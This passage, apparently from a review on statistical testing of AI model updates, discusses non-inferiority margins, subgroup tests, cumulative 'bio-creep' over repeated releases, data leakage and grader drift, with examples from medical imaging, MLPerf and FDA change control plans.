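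| Dataset | Loss in points | CALD with TabPFN | CALD with TabICL | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit default | 2.8 | 100% | 24% | 100% |
| US census income (Folktables) | 3.1 | 2% | 58% | 77% |
| Bank telephone sales | 4.4 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Celebrity photographs | 4.5 | 73% | 3% | 100% |

The nearest-neighbour detector's high numbers in this table make it look indiscriminate under the 4.8-point threshold, but better than CALD on these datasets under a 2-point margin. It would still be a poor choice for someone who wants few false alarms, because it always raised an alarm on two other datasets where accuracy had improved. But Nguyen and colleagues present CALD's balance between detecting harm and avoiding false alarms as its main advantage, and the size of that advantage depends on a threshold that would have been different with more test cases.

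Measurement noise is more useful for planning how many cases a test needs.

### Margins borrowed from clinical trials

Müller and colleagues defended their 2-point margin for the speech detector DETECT-3B-Omni partly by pointing to the wider margins of clinical trials. Their margin is narrower in percentage points, but it allows a larger relative increase in errors than one of those trial margins, 8 points for a second course of antibiotics, allows in second courses. The detector was more than 99% accurate on AI-generated speech, so a 2-point fall could triple its error rate, from 1% to 3%. The antibiotic margin matches CAP-IT's, which allowed a rise from 15% to 23%, or about one and a half times as many.

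An evaluator who takes a margin from a published trial relies on that trial's justification for it, and many published trials give none. Copying the reasoning of a good trial, as Chen and Pan tried to do, is more useful because readers can then check each step against the new problem.

### Limits chosen after the results

Besides the 3-point margin, Kadadekar set a limit on Cohen's h, the difference between two rates after converting each rate p to 2 × arcsin(√p). The largest h among 17 comparisons of how often models refused harmful requests was 0.024, and Kadadekar then chose a limit of 0.1, about four times as large.

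A limit set this way will always pass the data used to set it. Kadadekar calls this circularity "a real methodological weakness" and tried to fix it by deriving the limit from ten of the comparisons and testing it on the other seven. The new limit was 0.097, and all seven passed. The largest difference among those seven was zero to three decimal places, so they would have passed almost any limit.

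Kadadekar also suggests that future users could adopt 0.2, a conventional boundary for small effects, as a more conservative choice, but a higher cut-off is easier to pass. In one comparison, the original model refused 79% of harmful requests. A cut-off of 0.1 allows that rate to fall to about 75%, and 0.2 allows about 70%. Both are looser than the 3-point margin, so in this case the second limit adds no protection against a loss.

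Evaluators who set a margin after seeing the results should preferably disclose this, but disclosure doesn't restore the test's stated error rate. Readers can still use such a study if it reports the confidence interval for each loss, because they can then apply their own margin, as they can with Gringras's results.

### Margins written into release rules

An organisation that compares many models can fix one margin for all of them, as the computing benchmark MLPerf Inference does. The benchmark measures how fast different machines run standard AI models, and companies could gain speed by compressing a model until its answers deteriorate. To prevent this, the main division usually requires a compressed model to reach 99% of the reference model's accuracy, and some tasks have a stricter version that requires 99.9%.

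The 99% target is a relative margin on accuracy, so its size in points depends on the task. For ResNet-50, an image classifier that the benchmark used for years, the reference accuracy was 76.46% and the minimum about 75.7%, which allows a loss of 0.76 points, or 3% more errors. A submission passes if its measured score reaches the target, with no allowance for sampling error. This point-estimate rule works well enough on 50,000 test images. If the original and compressed versions gave different answers on 5% of them, the standard error of the loss would be 0.1 points.

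The 99.9% target is more sensitive to the choice of questions. On a language task with a reference score near 91, it allows a loss of only 0.09 points. If the test had 10,000 questions, each marked right or wrong, and the two models differed in correctness on 1% of them, the standard error of the difference in their scores would be 0.1 points. A pass would then show that the compressed model did well enough on those questions, but would be weak evidence of its performance on new ones. That is sufficient for a contest in which everyone answers the same questions, but a hospital could not rely on it to choose a classifier.

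Hou and colleagues wrote a similar rule for updates to their decision model. A new version has to beat the old one on every type of judgement where there is room for improvement, with the lower 95% confidence bound on its gain above zero. The rule also limits any regression to one percentage point and requires at least 200 labelled cases for each type of judgement. With 200 cases, one point is only two answers, so the test can hardly check the regression limit. The requirement for a proven gain is therefore much more demanding than that limit.

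The FDA leaves the choice of margin to the manufacturer. Its guidance, finalised in December 2024, lets the maker of an AI-enabled medical device submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the changes the company intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application each time, if it follows the plan.

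The plan has to state in advance the performance criteria for accepting a change, but the guidance sets no general margin for a loss of accuracy. The developer of the X-ray classifier could propose that an update may miss at most one more tumour per hundred than the current version, and explain what that would mean for patients. The FDA would review the margin before anyone knew how the update had performed.

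## Many subgroups and repeated updates

A change control plan with a single margin limits the average loss across all patients from one update, but the hospital treats many kinds of patient and may install many updates. Suppose an update lowers accuracy by 10 points for the 10% of patients whose X-rays come from a portable machine and has no effect on accuracy for the rest. The overall loss is 1 point, which is within the hospital's 2-point margin.

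### When every subgroup has to pass

The hospital could give each subgroup its own margin and approve the update only if it passes a non-inferiority test in all of them. Evaluators can run each of the 20 tests at α = 5%, without dividing α by 20 as they usually would. An update that loses too much in any subgroup must pass that subgroup's test to be approved. The chance of that is at most 5%, and requiring the update to pass the other 19 tests can only lower its chance of approval.

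Requiring an update to pass a test in every subgroup can lead to good updates being rejected. If an update is acceptable in all 20 subgroups and each independent test has 80% power, the chance of passing them all is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. For an 80% chance overall, each test needs about 98.9% power. If the two versions differ in correctness on 5% of scans, a paired test with a 2-point margin then needs about 1,930 scans per subgroup, or 38,600 altogether. A single test of overall accuracy with the same margin and 80% power needs 773 scans.

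Radiologists would only have to label the scans on which the two versions disagree, because the others don't affect the difference in accuracy. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, bases a test on this. If the classifier reports only "tumour" or "no tumour", radiologists would label about 97 scans per subgroup. If the versions disagree on fewer than 2% of scans, the loss can't exceed 2 points, so no labels are needed. In Balachandran's experiments, 56% of harmless updates passed without any labels. The hospital would still have to collect 38,600 scans, which may be impossible for rare kinds of patient.

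### Approving only the subgroups that pass

The hospital might instead use the update for the subgroups that pass and keep the old version for the rest. It could then wrongly approve the update in any of the 20 subgroups. If the true loss were just over the margin in every subgroup, the chance of at least one wrong approval would be about 64%, so this rule does need a correction. Balachandran divides the allowed error by the number of subgroups, which keeps the overall chance at 5% or less.

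With that correction, reaching 80% power takes about 1,660 scans per subgroup, and an update that is acceptable everywhere would pass in 16 of the 20 subgroups on average. But the hospital has to run both versions, and it can choose between them only for subgroups it can identify before diagnosis.

### Certifying an upgrade slice by slice

Zhang and colleagues, whose upgrade method supplied the earlier comparison of three release rules, require every subgroup to pass. They call the subgroups slices. The procedure has four steps:

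1. Before seeing any test results, the developer names the slices, such as languages or customer groups, and sets a margin for each.
2. The developer searches for a good candidate on development data, then freezes it.
3. Both versions answer the same new examples from each slice. The upper bound on a slice's loss is the observed loss plus √(2 ln(1/α)/n), for scores between 0 and 1 and n examples.
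4. The developer releases the candidate if every upper bound is within its margin. Otherwise all users keep the old version, including those in slices that passed.

If the test examples are independent and representative, a candidate whose loss of performance exceeds the margin on any slice has at most a 5% chance of being released. The share of released updates that are harmful can still exceed 5%. If a developer proposed only harmful updates, every update released would be harmful, even though few would pass. The guarantee also covers only the named slices, so it would not protect the patients with portable X-rays if nobody had listed them.

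The test must be corrected for the number of candidates, but not for the number of slices. Zhang and colleagues simulated a search through 100 candidates that were all slightly over the margin. When the developer could release any candidate that passed at α = 0.05, the search led to a harmful release 97.5% of the time. Dividing α by 100 reduced this to 3.0%. Choosing one candidate on separate data before the test also works.

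They also simulated a candidate that outperformed the old version by 0.01 on every slice, and set the margin at 0.02. The table shows how often the candidate passed an exact version of the test.

| Examples per slice | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 48% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 512 | 96% | 69% | 24% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures assume that sampling errors in different slices are unrelated. When all 32 slices shared the same errors, the pass rate with 512 examples rose from 24% to 96%. The pass rate might fall between these two values if the slices were translations of the same texts.

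Adding slices makes release more likely, not less, under the rule that releases a model unless a test detects harm. In the earlier simulation of a harmful candidate, going from one slice to 32 raised that rule's chance of releasing the candidate from 92.7% to 99.7%, because the correction for many tests made harm harder to detect. The non-inferiority test's chance of releasing it stayed below 3%.

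The experiments with real models are less encouraging. In the handwriting study, where each digit was a slice, a bad update trained the model further on only the digits 0 to 4. This cut overall accuracy to 73.0%, and accuracy on the worst-affected digit by 93 points on average. Candidates that blended the old and new weights repaired most of the damage but still failed. Zhang and colleagues then trained on all ten digits, which raised accuracy to 95.9%, but the blends from that update failed too.

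Shrinking the cautious bound's allowance to the 3-point margin would have required about 6,660 images per digit. For 20 subgroups and a 2-point margin, the paper's formula requires about 75,000 scans per subgroup, compared with 1,930 under the normal approximation. A developer with a test that needs less data could use the same procedure, but these experiments don't show it releasing a useful update to a real model.

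### How tolerated losses add up

After an update passes, it usually becomes the reference for the next one. If each version may be 2 points worse than the last, ten updates could lower the classifier's accuracy from 90% to 70%. Neither a stricter α nor more data would prevent this decline, because every test result could be correct. In a paired test with 100,000 scans and the same 5% discordance rate, an update that lost 1.7 points would pass more than 99% of the time.

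Drug researchers call this kind of decline bio-creep. Balachandran proposes to prevent it by spreading one error budget over an endless series of updates, for example in proportion to 1/k² for the kth update. With a total of 0.05, the first update gets an α of 0.030 and the tenth gets 0.0003. This leaves less than a 5% chance of ever approving an update that loses more than the margin allows, but losses within the margin can still add up. Ten updates that each lose 1.9 points could all be correctly approved, for a total loss of 19 points.

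Some self-updating systems compare each version with the one just before it. *Sports Agent* (2026) describes a data-analysis agent that revises its own components, then tries to merge or remove some of them. If simplifying lowers the score by no more than a set amount, the agent keeps the simpler version and starts the next round from it. Losses could accumulate over many rounds unless gains offset them or another check limits them.

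Accepting only improvements is safer, but an apparent improvement may be noise. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, studied developers who pick the best of several changes on one dataset and accept it if its score on that dataset went up. Across five collections of prediction tasks, 12.5% to 25.6% of the accepted changes brought no improvement on separate data. When the apparent gain was half a point or less, the share was 38% to 64%. Sunaryono's alternative chooses the change on one part of the data, judges it on another, and requires the lower bound on the gain to exceed a set minimum. It cut the share to 1.7% or less. The study tested single updates to many separate models, so it does not measure how far one model would decline over a series of updates.

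### How often bio-creep happens in medicine

Gladstone and Vach trace the worry about bio-creep at least to a 2003 article by D'Agostino and colleagues. Fleming (2007), in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, illustrates it with drugs for patients with a fever, few white blood cells and a possible fungal infection. The first drug won approval in the 1970s on trials with fewer than 100 patients. A second did equally well in a direct comparison with the first. The third, voriconazole, succeeded in 23.7% of patients, compared with 30.1% for the second, and the 95% interval for the loss ran from 0.1 to 12 percentage points. FDA advisers found this evidence inadequate in 2001. With a margin of 15 points, voriconazole would have passed, and a still weaker fourth drug could have passed by comparison with it.

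In *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated such chains as a placebo trial followed by ten non-inferiority trials, repeating each series 1,000 times. A new drug had to preserve half of the comparison drug's effect. When each drug's effect stayed constant over time, an ineffective drug was approved in at most 6% of series, and in most settings in fewer than 1%. The figure reached 16% when the share of patients who could respond to this type of drug fell steadily from 95% to 45%, and 23% in one setting where the new drugs also tended to be weaker than the current standard. Overestimating the first drug's effect made later failures more likely.

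These simulations probably understate the risk when every approved product becomes the next reference, because in the simulations a new drug usually replaced the standard only if its estimated effect was larger. A company that installs every acceptable update does not take this precaution.

Evidence from real trials is also fairly reassuring. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, collected results from 63 registered trials and found that the new treatments did slightly better than the old ones on average. They concluded that creep was "not imminent, at least on average", so a decline could still occur in particular fields. Poor assay sensitivity would make such a decline more likely. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior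 drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

### Simulated updates to medical AI

Developers can update software much faster than companies can develop drugs, so a chain of updates can quickly grow long. Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated such a chain for a diagnostic model in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). An update was acceptable if it improved sensitivity (the share of ill patients the model detects) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) and lowered neither by more than 5 percentage points.

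In one simulation, each proposed update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating which measure got worse. Each update looked like a reasonable trade-off, but together they made both measures worse. In another simulation, the proposed models improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table shows the specificity of the last approved model, and sensitivity was almost the same.

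| Each update has to be acceptable compared with | Steady decline | Rises and falls |
|---|---|---|
| (No updates allowed) | 78.7% | 69.7% |
| The latest approved version | 71.9% | 80.1% |
| The original version | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| Every earlier approved version | 78.1% | 79.9% |

When each update was compared with the latest version, the model lost about 7 points over roughly nine approved updates. Comparing with the original version prevented this, but it let later versions lose much of what earlier ones had gained. Comparing with every earlier approved version avoided both problems, because each new version had to stay close to the best one so far. This is another rule that requires passing every comparison, so no correction is needed for the number of earlier versions. Feng and colleagues did, however, divide an error budget among successive updates.

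The stricter policy was slower to approve good updates. When each proposed model was 4 points better than the one in use, average specificity over the period was 75.3%, compared with 77.0% for the policy based only on the latest version. Giving up those 1.7 points to avoid a possible 7-point decline seems worthwhile for a hospital unless large improvements are common.

### Fixed references, loss budgets and floors

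Zhang and colleagues mention a fixed reference and a cumulative budget as ways to control a series of releases, but do not test either. *EvalRx* (2026), a system for diagnosing and repairing models, keeps the original version available for every later comparison. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, similarly recommends basing margins partly on the comparison drug's original placebo trials.

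Testing against a fixed reference requires more scans as the model approaches the limit. If the current classifier is already 1.5 points worse than the original, an update that loses nothing more is only half a point from the 2-point limit. Showing that the total loss is within that limit then takes about 12,300 scans instead of 773, and more if the original and the update disagree on over 5% of scans. For staged changes, the developer can sometimes avoid a chain of comparisons by testing 8-bit, 4-bit and 3-bit versions against the original at the same time. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* similarly compares several treatment lengths in one trial instead of testing each against the last one approved.

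The original model also becomes outdated. If the hospital buys a scanner whose images the original classifier handles poorly, an updated version that performs within 2 points of that classifier is no longer good enough. Comparing updates with the best recent version helps, provided that version has been tested on images from the new scanner.

A fixed set of questions causes different problems. Once both versions score close to 100%, the benchmark is saturated and won't show a loss on harder cases. Questions can also leak into training data. Suppose the original scores 90%, and an update would score 84% on questions it has never seen. If 40% of the questions were in the update's training data and it answers all of those correctly, it will score 90.4%, and a 6-point loss will look like a small gain. Sunaryono cites a review that found some form of data leakage in 294 machine-learning papers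 across 17 fields. The remedy is to keep the original model and run both versions on new questions.

New questions often need a grader, and the grader may also have changed. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of AI models as essay graders, mostly older and newer versions of the same model, and found a significant shift in severity in every pair. An evaluator should have the same grader mark both models' answers instead of comparing new marks with old ones. If a vendor may withdraw the original model, the evaluator needs to save that model's answers while it still runs, but the saved answers can't cover questions written later.

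A budget for total loss sets the margins of successive updates so that their sum is acceptable. It doesn't require the original model, but small margins need large samples. Dividing 5 points among ten updates leaves a margin of half a point each, which takes about 12,400 scans per update to test. The hospital could instead subtract only the upper bound on each update's loss from the budget, but those bounds also add up. With 773 scans per test and no observed loss, each bound is about 1.3 points, so ten updates would use 13 points of the budget even if accuracy had never changed. If the original model is still available, comparing it directly with the tenth version gives a much tighter bound on the total loss.

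Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, limit the share of answers that change instead of the loss of accuracy. Before training, the developer declares which inputs the update is meant to affect, and the test counts changed answers everywhere else. The test needs no labels. If each of four updates changes at most 5% of answers outside its declared area, then after all four, at most 20% of all inputs are both outside every declared area and answered differently than by the original model. Ordinary training often exceeds such limits. In their experiments, only about 7% to 36% of the changes from narrow updates fell inside the declared area. Also training the new model to keep the old one's answers elsewhere brought changes outside the declared area under 5% for several updates. However, a 20% limit on changed answers still allows a large loss of accuracy, and the method did not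 work for open-ended chat.

An absolute floor, such as 88% accuracy, is the simplest safeguard because it requires neither the old model nor a record of past losses. It stops a long decline at a known point, but accuracy also depends on how difficult the cases are. If the hospital starts to receive sicker patients, an unchanged classifier may fall below 88%, and an easier mix of cases could keep a worse classifier above the floor. The hospital can use the floor as a backup while comparing each update with the best earlier version.

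Feng and colleagues found that their policies could not limit errors over an indefinitely long series of updates without giving up a lot of performance. They suggest approving routine updates automatically and having experts do a full review every couple of years. At the X-ray hospital, the experts could run the original model, the best earlier version and the current one on newly labelled scans, and report the loss of performance for each subgroup.
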